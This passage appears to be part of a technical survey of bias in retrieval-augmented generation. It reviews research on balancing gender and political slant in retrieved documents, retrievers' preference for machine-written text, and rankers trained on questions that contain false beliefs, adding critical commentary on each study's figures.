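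They also tried picking a document at random from the top three or top eight, with better matches more likely to be chosen. This had no noticeable effect because most of those documents leaned the same way, and random selection can't add a view that is missing from the candidates.

The linear pattern held for a second embedder and for other corpora. In a further test with Llama 405B, Kim and colleagues built a small corpus with equal numbers of documents about men and women, then varied the mix. The embedder that produced balanced answers with the equal mix still did so when the mix shifted slightly. With an embedder trained to lean much further, the relation between corpus bias and answer bias was no longer linear. A developer could therefore make ordinary updates to a corpus without retraining the embedder, but would need to test it again on a very different corpus.

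### What a balanced average can hide

Answer bias is averaged over many questions, so a score of zero can result from opposite leanings on different subjects cancelling out. Each answer can also still be one-sided. When the system retrieves only one document, someone who asks about the minimum wage gets one side's argument, and a daughter who asks about her elderly father's driving reads about either the risk of crashes or the difficulty older people have getting around without a car.

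Retrieving documents from both sides would help with this, though a model can still favour the slanted facts in some of them. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), covered in a later section, tests whether models do this by giving them a left, a centre and a right article on each question.

Zero is also a reasonable target only because Kim and colleagues chose questions where both kinds of answer are acceptable. If someone asks who won a particular election, the embedder should not prefer either sex. A developer would have to make sure that a reversal learned from open questions doesn't affect questions with one right answer. The search collections test this only indirectly.

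The political labels are uncertain too. Three people sorted 100 documents into left, centre and right, and pairs of them agreed 64% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the documents for the experiment, agreed with them 60% of the time. The two rates are close, but both are low enough that an embedder with a political score of zero might look slightly biased to a different judge.

The practical difficulty is finding the right embedder, which Kim and colleagues offer no way to calculate in advance. A developer has to write test questions like the ones users will ask, run them with the chosen language model and several embedders, and see which embedder balances the answers. The developer has to repeat the search after changing the language model or adding another kind of bias, since an embedder that balances gender may not balance politics. Kim and colleagues corrected gender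 and political bias separately, with only two groups in each. For more groups, they suggest training an embedder for each pair and combining the embedders, but they didn't try this.

Even for one model, sensitivity depends on the settings. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The answers followed the ideology of the retrieved text most closely at moderate temperatures and less closely at low ones. Kim and colleagues always took the most probable word, so their figures may not apply to systems with other settings.

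### Choosing the documents without retraining

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2025) showed in *ReFaRAG* that a developer can control the retrieved bias without training an embedder. They divided a political corpus into a liberal half and a conservative half and retrieved the best document from each. The system gave the language model the conservative document with probability m and the liberal one otherwise. The expected embedder bias is 2m − 1, so a bias of 0.40 requires the conservative document 70% of the time. The answer bias again varied roughly linearly with the embedder bias in the four models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

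This gives precise control, but somebody has to label every document by side. Zhao and colleagues could skip that work because the statements in their corpus were already labelled left or right. Ordinary web pages have no such labels, and many support both sides or neither.

They also recorded refusals, which complicate the bias score. Without a document, Gemma 2 9B refused to choose on 85.5% of the 200 questions. A refusal counts as 0, so the model's score of −0.145 looks close to neutral, but that score is possible only if all 29 of its choices were liberal. Mistral refused 73.5% of the questions and scored −0.22, or about −0.83 on the questions it answered. With a document, the refusal rates fell to 8% and 0.5%. The political bias that Kim and colleagues found in Gemma 9B might also look mild partly because of refusals, which they don't report.

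In 2026, the same team extended the relation to several documents, in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

E₁ is the average bias of the documents in first position, w₁ is the model's sensitivity to that position, and so on for each of the k documents. The constant b covers the model's own bias and everything else. To estimate the weights, the researchers ran each model on many mixtures of documents, up to 243 when k was five. They tested the estimates by predicting the answer bias for mixtures they had left out. For politics, the predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variation. The lowest figure was 40%, for Gemma on gender questions with five documents.

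Llama 3.1 8B relied most on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave later documents more weight on gender questions. A balancing passage in fifth place might therefore have little effect in one system and a substantial effect in another. Each document had less influence as the number of documents grew.

Their selection method, FARO, uses these weights to choose documents. It gives each document a score for each position:

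score = relevance − (μ / number of questions) × w × a

Here w is the weight of the position, a is 1 or −1 depending on the document's group, and μ sets the strength of the correction. For each question, FARO finds the arrangement with the highest total score. It repeats this for 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted answer bias is within 0.1 of zero. The table shows the measured bias with five documents, before and after the correction.

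| Model | Political bias | Relevance kept | Gender bias | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.250 to 0.040 | 1.00 | −0.664 to −0.132 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.135 to −0.130 | 1.00 | −0.418 to −0.250 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.365 to 0.080 | 0.89 | −0.495 to −0.155 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.420 to −0.040 | 0.88 | −0.482 to −0.091 | 0.95 |

A relevance of 1 means FARO kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 would mean it chose the five least relevant. Relevance here is the embedder's own similarity score, so the figures don't show whether the answers became less useful.

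The measured bias ended within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 settings with two, three or five documents. Gemma's political answers stayed outside that limit each time. FARO had wrongly predicted that their bias was already small enough, so it kept the most relevant documents. With two documents, Qwen's political bias overshot zero, going from −0.38 to 0.14.

The gender results also show that the source of a bias can depend on the test. Here, each question offered a choice between a man and a woman from the same occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B was almost neutral, at −0.07. With one document from a corpus that leaned towards men, it scored −0.80, the same as the embedder. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the same model scored −0.52 without documents, probably because it had to generate a name. A developer would need a strongly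 reversed embedder for open questions, but perhaps only a neutral one for a choice between two names.

### When the answers follow the ranking

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, compared rankers using 4,800 Wikipedia articles about prominent people, half of them women, in 48 fields. The system gave GPT-4o-mini five articles and asked for influential people or role models in a field. Tikoo measured women's share of exposure, which gives more weight to higher positions in the ranking, and their share of the articles cited in the answers. Tikoo also measured utility, the proportion of people in the answers whom the model cited correctly from the retrieved articles.

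| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for women | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Exposure balanced position by position | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Reserving places for women more than doubled their exposure with no loss of utility. Their exposure was still well below half, because a woman in fifth place gets less exposure than a man in first. The ranker that corrected for position balanced exposure, but utility fell to 61%. Tikoo attributes the drop to less relevant articles moving up the list.

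Tikoo concludes that retrieval contributes more to this kind of bias than the language model does. The experiment was bound to favour that conclusion, because the prompt told the model to name only people in the retrieved articles. The model could choose among the five, but it couldn't add a man it remembered from training. In a system without that rule, the answers might follow the ranking less closely.

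Even so, they didn't match the ranking exactly. When exposure was almost equal, 63% of the citations went to women. A straight line through the first and last rows suggests that answers would be balanced if women had about 42% of the exposure. To balance the answers with this model and prompt, the ranking would therefore have to lean slightly towards men, the opposite of the correction that Kim and colleagues needed.

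## Retrievers that prefer machine-written text

An embedder can also be biased by whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, regardless of its topic. Suppose a retired driving examiner publishes a page on how to tell when an older driver needs a new test, and someone else publishes a chatbot's rewrite of it. The two pages have the same content, so they should be equally relevant to a daughter who asks whether her father should still be driving. Many embedders nevertheless rank the rewrite higher, a tendency called source bias.

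The name comes from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Embedders searched the human and machine versions about equally well when the two were in separate corpora. When the two sets of abstracts were mixed, an embedder called ANCE scored 24.7 out of 100 on nDCG for the top result if only the machine-written versions counted as right, and 15.3 if only the human ones did. The paper reports this gap as a percentage of the average of the two scores, here −47%, where −200% would mean that the human versions scored zero. A ranker called monoT5 favored machine text more strongly, at −67%.

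### The rewrite as a counterfactual

The examiner's page and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair because they have the same content but different authors. The rewrite keeps the original's relevance label, so the difference between their scores measures the bias. Lu and colleagues measured gender bias in a similar way, using matched sentences. A developer can train an embedder to reduce the difference in scores.

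This counterfactual changes much more of the text than swapping "he" for "she" does. A Wikipedia passage and its rewrite typically shared only about 40% of their combined vocabulary, and rewrites also tend to be shorter. Because the two versions differ in several ways at once, including length, fluency and choice of words, comparing them can't show which difference the embedder responds to. A rewrite may also garble a fact, in which case a lower score would be correct.

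### Relevance training and the preference

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough study, *Data, Not Model*, which was retitled *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* in its April 2026 revision. They tested 13 embedders on 14 search collections covering subjects from Covid research to finance. Each collection included a Llama 2 rewrite of every human passage alongside the original.

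Their preference measure comes from *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). It weights the top five places by position, as NFaiRR does. The score is the human-written passages' share of the total weight minus the machine-written passages' share. If machine text takes the first, third and fifth places, the score is −0.28. A score of −0.10 means that machine text has 55% of the weight and human text 45%. The measure counts every passage in the top five, relevant or not.

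Five embedders trained mainly on relevance labels, such as those in MS MARCO, favoured machine text in 69 of 70 tests, usually by less than 0.2. Five general-purpose embedders and three trained without relevance labels showed no common pattern. One general-purpose embedder, BCE, strongly favoured human text on most collections.

GTE-base, the embedder that Kim and colleagues retrained for gender and politics, doesn't fit this division well. It favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 collections, by an average of 0.07. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the rewrites with ones longer than the originals, its average preference fell to almost zero, so it may simply have favoured short passages. The longer rewrites also weakened the preference in the five relevance-trained embedders, but usually didn't remove it.

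To test the effect of training directly, Huang and colleagues took the three embedders that had not been trained on relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. The averages below come from their results on the 14 collections. The average size measures how large the preferences were, regardless of whether they were for human or machine text.

| Embedder | Average preference, before and after | Average size, before and after |
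|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.02, −0.07 | 0.14, 0.09 |
| E5, unsupervised version | −0.02, −0.11 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| SimCSE | 0.17, −0.09 | 0.18, 0.09 |

Before relevance training, the preferences were mild only in two of the averages, though Huang and colleagues describe them as mild. Contriever scored 0.28 on one collection and −0.27 on another. Relevance training made the preferences smaller on the whole, but nearly all of them then favoured machine text. A consistent preference for machine text is probably worse for human authors than a larger preference that changes direction from subject to subject.

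Xion and Nejdl (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On Dai and colleagues' scale, training on MS MARCO moved Contriever from 20 to −26 on the scientific abstracts and from 18 to −23 on Wikipedia. They report that this training consistently shifted rankings towards machine text, but in their figures for the top result, only five of eight combinations of embedder and collection moved that way. The other three moved away from machine text, though seven of the eight favoured it after training.

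The two teams got opposite results from training on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues found that an embedder trained only on this data favoured machine text on all 14 collections, by an average of 0.26. Xion and Nejdl found that training on it made all four of their embedders favour human text, with Contriever scoring highest at 96. They tested these embedders on the same collection of human passages used in training, which may account for part of the difference. When they trained Contriever on the machine rewrites instead, its score fell to −50, which suggests that training an embedder on synthetic text can make it favour machine text.

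### How style becomes a sign of relevance

Huang and colleagues trace the preference to the training data. In MS MARCO, the passages marked relevant come mostly from edited pages, while the rest include forum posts and boilerplate. The relevant passages have lower perplexity, meaning that a language model finds them easier to predict, and slightly more specific vocabulary. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. The differences are small, with perplexity lower by 0.21 standard deviations for relevant passages and 0.27 for rewrites.

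Contrastive training rewards an embedder for separating relevant from irrelevant examples by any means available. For a question q and a passage with content M and style A, the best possible score is:

score = log(p⁺(M | q) / p⁻(M | q)) + log(p⁺(A | q, M) / p⁻(A | q, M)) + constant

Here p⁺ is the probability among the relevant training examples, and p⁻ is the probability among the irrelevant ones. The second term is zero only if style has the same distribution in both groups for given content. If polished writing is twice as common among relevant examples as among irrelevant ones with the same content, it adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. The embedder has learned a real correlation between polish and relevance in its training data, and it applies that correlation to machine text, which is polished for a different reason.

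The same pattern appears in the vectors. Huang and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors of relevant and irrelevant passages, then did the same for rewrites and originals. On most collections, the two average differences pointed in much more similar directions than random vectors would.

The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment that changed only the irrelevant examples. Huang and colleagues first trained BERT on MS MARCO in the standard way, which includes irrelevant passages that a search engine finds for each question. The average preference was −0.10. They then used only passages marked relevant to *other* questions as the irrelevant examples, so that the relevant and irrelevant examples were equally polished, and the average preference shrank to −0.02. Some of that improvement comes from opposite preferences cancelling out, since the average size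 of the preference, ignoring its direction, only halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. On the Covid collection, the score was still −0.18.

A further control tested whether harder examples cause the bias. The team used keyword search to find closely matching irrelevant passages, but only among answers to other questions. The average preference stayed at −0.02, so the difference in style seems to matter more than the difficulty.

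### Is perplexity the cause?

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Perplexity Trap*. Embedders usually start from a model trained to fill in missing words. Wang and colleagues prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that training for retrieval moves a passage's vector in the same direction as training for word prediction. An embedder would then score predictable text higher even if its relevance labels were perfectly balanced, and better embedders would be more biased.

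They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at various temperatures. Less random rewrites had lower perplexity, and ANCE gave them higher scores. To estimate the effect of perplexity itself, they used a method from economics called instrumental variables, with authorship as the instrument. With only two kinds of author, the estimate amounts to a ratio:

β = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

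This attributes the whole gap in scores to perplexity, which is correct only if nothing else about a rewrite affects its score. The experiment with longer rewrites suggests that length affects it. The estimate was also statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of embedder and collection.

Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the embedder's own encoder and checked whether the more predictable passage in each pair scored higher. For Contriever on the scientific abstracts, the more predictable passage scored higher 42% of the time before training on MS MARCO and 46% after, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues found that predictable passages score higher across 57.6 million question-passage pairs, but those passages also differ in content.

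These embedders probably score text partly on fluency. But Huang and colleagues halved the preference without changing the underlying model, so how embedders begin their training can't fully explain it.

### Subtracting the machine direction

Huang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. For many pairs of machine-written and human-written passages, they subtract the human passage's vector from the machine passage's vector. They average these differences and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction. They then remove the component along that direction from every passage's vector, as in one round of the nullspace projection that Ravfogel and colleagues used to remove gender information. Since every passage gets the same treatment, nobody has to detect which ones a machine wrote.

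Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the average difference between a rewrite and its original is (0, 0.2). Then n is (0, 1), and the projection sets the second number to zero. For a question with the vector (1, 0.5), the scores are:

| Passage | Vector before | Score before | Vector after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.75 | (0.7, 0) | 0.70 |
| Typical rewrite | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.85 | (0.7, 0) | 0.70 |
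| Unusual rewrite | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.95 | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 |

The typical rewrite loses its whole advantage, while the unusual one keeps half because it also differs from the original in another direction. Nearly all real rewrites are unusual in this sense. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the cosine similarity between a single rewrite's difference from its original and the average difference was typically 0.15, so only about 2% of the squared difference lay along n. For one passage, the similarity was −0.22, so that rewrite had moved the opposite way along n. Like other linear erasure methods, the projection can equalise averages while leaving differences between individual passages.

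For each test, the researchers estimated n from the other collections, as a developer with a new corpus would have to do. The table gives results for the five relevance-trained embedders over all 14 collections.

| Embedder | Average preference before | Average preference after | Share of average size remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.106 | −0.014 | 39% |
| RetroMAE | −0.099 | −0.039 | 44% |
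| coCondenser | −0.104 | −0.055 | 54% |
| TAS-B | −0.115 | −0.071 | 62% |
| DRAGON | −0.099 | −0.067 | 68% |

Huang and colleagues report that 13% of ANCE's bias remains on average, but opposite biases cancel out in that average. ANCE still favoured machine text by 0.13 on two fact-checking collections and now favoured human text by 0.10 on a third. The last column, calculated from Huang and colleagues' results, avoids this cancelling.

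They repeated the test on five collections with rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The projection reduced the preference in 23 of 25 tests, and in the other two the preference was already close to zero. The average size of the preference fell to between 24% and 52% of its original value, depending on the embedder. They reran the whole procedure on the new text, so this shows that the method works for another generator, but it doesn't clearly show that a direction learned from one generator's writing works on another's. This matters because the web contains text from many models, often edited by people.

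### Training and correcting with pairs

Dai and colleagues had used pairs in training from the start. They add a penalty to the ordinary ranking loss:

L = L_rank + α × sum of max(0, score of rewrite − score of original)

The penalty is zero whenever the human original scores at least as high as its rewrite, so it doesn't limit how strongly the embedder can favor human text. A large α led to a strong preference for human text. For ANCE on the scientific abstracts, the score for the top result was −47% with no penalty, 15% at α = 0.0005 and 135% at α = 0.01, where human versions scored about five times as high as the rewrites. BERM, the other embedder, came closest to neutral at α = 0.0005, with −5%.

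The correction in *Perplexity Trap* leaves the embedder alone and adjusts each passage's score by its perplexity P:

corrected score = score − βP

Suppose a rewrite scores 0.82 with a perplexity of 2, and the original scores 0.80 with a perplexity of 3. Then β is −0.02, and both corrected scores are 0.86. Wang and colleagues needed only 128 training examples to estimate β for each embedder, but an estimate from one collection may be wrong for another. On a collection of scientific papers, ANCE started with almost no preference, at −2%, and the correction moved it to 26% in favour of human text. On Covid research, the correction moved TAS-B from −73% to −37%.

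Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on 25 tests and found that 51% of the preference remained after projection and 65% after the perplexity correction. Nearly all of the difference came from ANCE. The two methods did about equally well for DRAGON, RetroMAE and TAS-B.

The remedies differ more in what they cost:

| Remedy | Reported loss of nDCG, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Penalty on pairs (Dai and colleagues) | None for two embedders searching human-written abstracts |
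| Equally polished irrelevant examples (Huang and colleagues) | 1.8 on average |
| Perplexity correction (Wang and colleagues) | Under 2 in 17 of 18 tests, 7.8 in the other |
| Projection (Huang and colleagues) | 0.1 to 0.3 on average |

These figures come from different embedders and collections, so they give only a rough ranking. The projection figure also comes from an earlier version of the experiment, which removed less of the preference. Huang and colleagues don't report ranking quality for the later version, which may reduce it more.

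Whether to aim for zero is partly a question of values. Dai and colleagues point out that a user may not care who wrote a good page, but a website that wants people to keep writing might choose to favour human writers. Losing first place to a copy of his own work harms the examiner even if the daughter reads the same advice.

### Effects on the answers

None of these debiasing studies measured what a language model writes from the retrieved passages. Other researchers have examined how machine-written sources affect answers, but they did not correct the embedder.

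Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, built pools of pages in which 67% were machine-written, in the polished style that websites use to attract search traffic. Machine text made up more than 80% of what the system retrieved, yet the answers' accuracy stayed stable. Accurate answers can still be slanted if the machine-written pages all leave out the same thing.

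The model that writes the answer may or may not prefer machine text itself. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that language models favour some texts when they act as judges but not when they answer from retrieved passages. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), however, responses collapsed when a model retrieved articles it had written itself, and a single such article could be enough because it had a disproportionate influence on the response. An embedder that favours machine text would presumably make such retrievals more common, but testing this would require comparing answers before and after debiasing the embedder, which nobody seems to have done.

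## Training a document filter on questions that contain a false belief

Slant can also come from the person asking, because an embedder scores passages higher when they share the question's premise. For example, a search for "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" will tend to return passages that say it does. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranker to rank passages higher if they lead a language model to the right answer even when the question contains a false belief. Their system, CoRM-RAG, answered more of these questions correctly than a system with an ordinary ranker, but about two thirds of the improvement also appeared on questions with no false belief.

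### How beliefs get into questions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on it with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, depending on the topic. The direction was weakly correlated with the person's belief, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24.

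The results then affected what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. With ChatGPT instead of Google, the difference was 0.50, even though ChatGPT's answers included the opposing view. Few people seem to slant their searches on purpose. When participants chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm a belief.

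False beliefs also mislead commercial systems. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC News stories in February 2026. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly fell to between 19% and 70% when the questions contained subtle errors, such as a reader might make by misremembering a story. The most accurate chatbot noticed 59% of the errors, while the one that noticed the most, 80%, came second in accuracy because its retrieval was worse. Better retrieval, which CoRM-RAG tries to provide, can therefore help even when the model doesn't notice the false belief.

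### Three ways to alter a question

Liu and colleagues took questions with known answers from Natural Questions and had a language model alter them in three ways.

| Alteration | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting? |
| Confirmation bias | How tall is Mount Everest? | As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest? |
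| Distraction | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | The same question, followed by a sentence about the eyes of the mantis shrimp |

To create a question with a false premise, the model inserts a wrong answer taken from another question in the collection. For confirmation bias, it adds a false claim about history, quantities or relationships. The remaining third of the questions contain a distraction but no false belief, so they don't test the effect of false beliefs.

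The altered question must keep the original's subject, question word and correct answer. It also can't contain words such as "actually" that would reveal the false claim.

The rule about the right answer excludes "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" because that question has no right answer to keep, and a good reply would reject it. The training therefore covers false beliefs that someone mentions in passing while asking something answerable, but not questions that make no sense without the false belief, which are probably more dangerous.

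### Counterfactual risk

Each altered question is a counterfactual copy of the original. A passage is useful if the language model gives the right answer to all of these copies after reading it. For a passage d and a question x with the right answer y, Liu and colleagues define the passage's utility as:

U(d, x) = average over alterations δ of [1 if M(x + δ, d) = y, otherwise 0]

M(x + δ, d) is the model's answer to the altered question after reading the passage. The counterfactual risk, 1 − U, is the chance of a wrong answer. The aim is to find the passage that minimises this risk.

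Because U is an average, a passage can fail on every question of one kind and still score well. The formula also doesn't subtract the score the model could have gotten without the passage. If the model can already name the painter of the Mona Lisa, a passage about frames could get a high score.

The term "counterfactual risk minimization" is older and originally meant something else. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, coined it for learning from logs. A search engine's log records which result it showed and whether the user clicked, but not what the user would have done with a different result. Their method reweights the logged outcomes to estimate how a new policy π would have performed, and penalises policies whose estimates are unreliable. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) gives the quantity to minimise as:

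R̂(π) + λ√(V̂(π)/n)

R̂ is the estimated risk, V̂ is the variance of the reweighted outcomes, n is the number of log entries and λ sets the size of the penalty. Liu and colleagues don't need to estimate missing outcomes in this way, because a language model can answer every version of a question.

### From altered questions to a small ranker

Computing U for 100 passages while a user waits would take hundreds of calls to a language model. So Liu and colleagues computed it in advance for about 10,000 questions and trained a small ranker, the evidence critic, to predict it. For the Mona Lisa question, the process would go like this:

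1. Qwen3-32B, a language model, writes five altered versions of the question.
2. The embedder Contriever searches with the original question and with each altered version. The original finds a museum page that names Leonardo da Vinci. The version that mentions Michelangelo also finds an essay about Michelangelo's years in Florence.
3. A second model, Qwen3-14B, answers all five altered questions with each passage in turn. Suppose it gets four right with the museum page and none with the essay. Their scores, s, are then 0.8 and 0.
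4. For each altered question, the training data combines one passage that the original question found, with a score above 0, and ten passages that the altered question found, all with a score of 0.
5. The critic reads the altered question together with each of the 11 passages and learns to put the museum page first.

The critic's output for a passage is a number z, which the function σ converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

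ranking loss = −log(exp(z⁺) / sum of exp(z) over the 11 passages)

confidence loss = −sum of [s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(z))]

Here z⁺ is the output for the museum page. The ranking loss falls as the page moves ahead of the other ten, and the confidence loss is lowest when the page's predicted score is 0.8.

The published ranking loss is more general and gives each passage credit in proportion to s. Liu and colleagues say this stops the critic from treating the ranking as winner-take-all. However, only one passage in each group has an s above 0, so it gets all the credit and the formula reduces to the one above. The ranking loss therefore treats a passage that worked for one of five altered questions the same as a passage that worked for all five, and only the confidence loss distinguishes between them.

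### When the system declines to answer

The system does not need a label for whether a user's question contains a false belief. Contriever retrieves 100 passages, and the critic scores and sorts them. If the best score is below a threshold γ, the system declines to answer. Otherwise, it gives the language model the passages that score at least γ, up to a fixed maximum. With γ at 0.6 and top scores of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.40, the model would receive two passages.

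Declining to answer low-scoring questions improved accuracy on the altered test questions. Of the questions it answered, the system got 52.6% right when it declined none, 62.0% when it declined the lowest-scoring fifth, and 78.0% when it declined half. But even when it declined half, 22% of its answers were wrong, and the figures imply that it would have answered about 27% of the declined questions correctly. With the ordinary ranker, declining low-scoring questions hardly improved accuracy.

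According to Liu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 admits only passages with an 80% chance of withstanding a false belief. Their results support a weaker claim, that low scores are associated with wrong answers. A developer would have to check what a score of 0.8 means on their own corpus.

### Results on altered and unaltered questions

The main test used 3,610 altered questions from the Natural Questions test set. Qwen3-8B answered them without the option to decline, and GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

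| Method | Natural Questions, unaltered | Natural Questions, altered | WebQA, unaltered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, no ranker | 45.8 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary ranker | 46.1 | 40.9 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Ranker trained on altered questions | 54.3 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o as ranker | 54.5 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 |

CoRM-RAG beat the ordinary ranker by 11.7 points on the altered questions, but also by 7.8 points on the unaltered ones. The critic was trained on Natural Questions and the ordinary ranker on MS MARCO, so the critic's training data was closer to the test questions. The critic also started from DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer model than the ordinary ranker's BERT-large.

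The fairest comparison is with the ranker in the third row, which also trained on altered questions but learned to judge passages one at a time instead of comparing them within a group. It did as well as CoRM-RAG on unaltered questions and 4.6 points worse on altered ones. This gap may partly reflect a difference in the amount of training data. The paper describes the two methods' data as exactly the same, but elsewhere it equates the ranker's data with one alteration per question, while the critic had five. A critic trained with one alteration per question still did better than the ranker, but the paper doesn't state by how much.

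CoRM-RAG scored slightly higher than GPT-4o when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank passages by relevance and by their ability to correct misconceptions. The lead was 1.6 points on the altered questions and 0.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and some of that may be chance. The critic's main advantage is speed, since it took about a fifth of a second per question and GPT-4o took about 20 seconds.

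How well the critic protects against false beliefs also depends on the model that writes the answer. With CoRM-RAG, altering the questions lowered scores by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.9 for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama 3 8B. The drop for Llama 3 8B was larger than the drop for Qwen3-8B with the ordinary ranker.

The critic moved useful passages up the list. For 2,728 of the altered questions, at least one of the 100 retrieved passages contained the answer. On these questions, the critic put such a passage first 48.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the ordinary ranker. For the other 882 questions, none of the passages contained the answer, so no ranker could have put one first. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 100 raised CoRM-RAG's accuracy by 8.7 points, which suggests that false beliefs often push good passages far down the embedder's results.

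A right answer doesn't necessarily correct the false belief. Hearing that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa corrects the belief that Michelangelo did. But someone who thinks Everest is the shortest peak in the Himalayas and asks how tall it is can get the correct height and still believe the other peaks are taller. The test would count that answer as a success.

### A different writer, the same templates

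Qwen3-32B wrote the alterations for training and GPT-4o wrote those for the test, so the critic could not score well just by recognising one model's phrasing. The test questions also did not appear in training.

But both models followed the same three templates and the same rules, and the critic didn't generalise well from one template to another. When Liu and colleagues left false premises out of the training and kept the amount of data constant, accuracy on false-premise questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Leaving out confirmation bias lowered accuracy on confirmation-bias questions from 53.5% to 45.2%. The critic might therefore help much less if a real user's false belief fits none of the templates.

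The altered questions also seem fairly easy. They lowered the score of the system with the ordinary ranker by only 5.2 points, while the false premises in the news questions lowered the scores of commercial chatbots by at least 18. The two tests differ in many ways, but a false belief probably does more harm when the answer depends on it. A better test would use questions written by people who hold false beliefs.

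### CF-RAG: altering the question at answer time

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses altered questions without training a critic. Its system, CF-RAG, is meant to separate evidence that settles a question from evidence that only resembles it. An unofficial summary of the paper by Papernotes uses the question "Who is the lead actor in The Dark Knight?" Many reviews of the film praise Heath Ledger, who played the villain, so an ordinary system may name him instead of Christian Bale.

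CF-RAG's alterations do the opposite of CoRM-RAG's. CoRM-RAG changes the wording and keeps the right answer, while CF-RAG keeps the topic and changes the question so that it has a different answer. According to Papernotes, the system works in five steps:

1. A language model writes three counterfactual questions, such as "Who played the main villain in The Dark Knight?"
2. The system retrieves passages for the original question and for the counterfactual ones, and removes duplicates.
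3. It sorts the passages into four groups by topic.
4. The model drafts three answers, each from a different selection of passages.
5. The system scores the drafts and returns the best one, or combines them if they disagree strongly.

The score of a draft is:

score = 0.6 × consistency + 0.4 × average of [s(q, e) − highest s(q′, e)]

Consistency measures how well the draft fits its own passages. In the second term, s(q, e) is a ranker's score for passage e on the original question q, and q′ stands for the counterfactual questions. For example, a cast list that names Bale as the lead might score 0.9 on the original question and 0.3 on the question about the villain, so it contributes 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A review of Ledger's performance that scores 0.7 and 0.9 contributes −0.2.

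This works only if the counterfactual questions have different answers. Another of the summary's examples is "Who is the lead actor in Batman Begins?", but Bale is the lead in that film too. A passage that names him as the star of both films would answer both questions and lose points, although it is correct.

Papernotes reports that CF-RAG, tested with Llama 3 8B, exactly matched the reference answer on 88.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 36.0% for standard RAG. These questions require facts from more than one document. Across five question sets, CF-RAG averaged 76.2% and standard RAG averaged 35.9%. CF-RAG took about 1.4 times as long as standard RAG.

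Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from the counterfactual questions. Without them, CF-RAG still scored 78.5% on HotpotQA and kept about four fifths of its lead over standard RAG. Removing only the counterfactual part of the score lowered the result more, to 73.2%. The extra searches probably bring in passages about the villain, which the system is less able to filter out without that part of the score.

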